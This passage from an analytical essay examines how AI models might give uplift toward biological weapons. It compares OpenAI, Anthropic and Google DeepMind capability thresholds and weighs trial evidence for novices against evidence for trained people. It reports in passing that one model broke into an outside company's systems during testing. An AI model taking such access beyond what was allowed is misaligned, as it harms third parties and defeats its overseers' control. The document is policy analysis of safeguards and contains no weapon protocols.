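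That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but people who consult the same model often make the same mistakes, as many did in the trial's DNA task. A hundred attempts that follow the same bad advice may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

The case for caring about expertise is that a weapons project is long and needs reliability, recovery from unforeseen failures, and people who can judge their own results. Suppose a project has 20 stages and each works 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 work is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose people notice a failed stage with probability *r* and repeat it once. The chance of getting through each stage becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × *r* × 0.9. The whole project then succeeds about 18% of the time if they notice one failure in five, and about 57% of the time if they notice four in five.

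The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on recognising a bad result. Novices in the trials were poor at this, and the 2025 models given laboratory video weren't much better.

People who think only the pair's results matter can count noticing and repairing failures among those results. They are right that calling the pair an expert adds nothing to the harm, but whether it is one affects what we can predict. No responsible researcher will test a pair on a weapon, so evaluators have to judge from harmless tasks. An expert's success at several tasks in a field is good evidence about the expert's chances at others. If the pair has only shown that it can get particular results, we still don't know whether it would succeed at a new task.

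It also matters whether the competence stays with the model. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests companies do before each release. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards afterwards. METR notes that this doesn't work for releases nobody can roll back, such as models people have already downloaded.

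The plan is also weaker if the model is a coach, because tightening the safeguards would stop the model from helping, but people would keep the skills they had already learned from it.

### How developers word their thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for how much a model can help certain people, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. They don't ask whether the model and its user form an expert.

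OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole process "without human intervention", which would leave no need for a novice's hands. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

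OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same definitions for the upper two of its three tiers. The bottom tier covers models that give experts minor help. No tier obviously covers a model that gives trained people a lot of help with a known threat.

As an example of the middle tier, OpenAI describes information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that allows successful troubleshooting. In Collins's terms, this is close to interactional expertise. The model could meet this description through conversation alone, without seeing a bench.

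The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 also has two thresholds. The first covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain existing kinds of weapon and use them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

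The second threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This comes close to the claim that a model and its users together make an expert. That claim is much more plausible for this team than for a novice, because the team is already trained in lab work and the model mainly has to supply knowledge.

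The main threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It doesn't mention the actors' training, so it treats a beginner and a biologist with equally little money the same. The April update added a lower level for harm that is "significant but not severe".

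| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Creating a new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| Anthropic, existing weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon, and using it |
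| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with scientific training | Work that would otherwise need a leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind | Anyone with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

The companies revised these documents several times in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February, and in May it changed the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic considers the change a clarification.

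According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI is also rewriting its framework because one model may have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and another broke into an outside company's systems during testing. Neither reason involves biology. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its new models High.

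The thresholds are vague about reliability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to count as High. The first reading requires only the result claim, while the second requires something much stronger than the reliability claim. If 5% of novices succeeded in a trial, the result would fall between the two readings, so even a perfectly run trial wouldn't settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

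Companies haven't waited for proof that a model helps novices before adding safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected successors to its o3 model to reach the High threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, it treated the model as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had likewise added protections because it couldn't rule out uplift. So evidence about novices at the bench matters less for deciding whether to have safeguards than for deciding how strong they should be and whether a company could ever justify relaxing them.

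The thresholds depend on what people could do with a model, so they already cover a model with a camera. The tests may underestimate the risk from such a model, because it might help someone more by watching them work than its written answers suggest.

### Novices or trained people

*Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement" as two ways a model could contribute to biological threats. OpenAI also acknowledges both, and says the need for laboratories and materials is a barrier but not an absolute one. Researchers disagree about which kind of help to measure first.

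The main argument for measuring how much a model helps novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a massive scale if they could. Among 300 million Americans, there would be 300 such people. Among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology, the expected number is 0.2, so there would probably be none. Novices would then be the greater danger even if each had only a thousandth of an expert's chance of success.

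This assumes that murderous intent is equally common in both groups and leads to an attempt equally often. It also leaves out everyone in between, such as people with a bachelor's degree in biology who are good at using AI. There are far more of them than PhDs, and they need less help than complete beginners.

Those who would rather measure how much a model helps trained people cite past cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was probably a senior biodefence researcher. Aum is an awkward example, though, because its trained members failed to make an effective biological weapon. Their failure supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that a group needs more than qualified people. It also suggests that a model might be most helpful to people who have some training but are stuck on particular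 problems.

A stronger argument is that trained people will probably benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can reject a bad answer. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with partial training may have been getting dangerous help for a while. Trials also take a long time to organise, which would delay the warning further.

The evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In a 2024 study by OpenAI with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, access to a model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic with 33 participants, PhD-level biologists planning a virology task scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. That difference was significant, although the graders didn't consider even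 the best plans fully workable. These results suggest that models help trained people with written tasks, but there seems to be no published trial of whether they help trained people with lab work.

METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices because expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely in ability, so a small trial could have two very unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert work both with and without a model, as some people did in Zhang and colleagues' desk study. However, anything they learn from the model can hide part of the uplift.

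Which group to worry about depends partly on whether a model and a novice together amount to an expert. If a model can form an expert with almost any adult, the main concern should be the large number of novices. If the model is more like a coach, it helps most those who can already do much of the work. The bench evidence leans towards the coach, since novices with models got further but rarely finished. A trial that gave the same model to beginners, biology graduates and experienced technicians, and let it watch all of them, would provide firmer evidence either way. Without such a trial, a low success rate among novices is weak evidence that a model is safe in the hands of someone with a few years of training.
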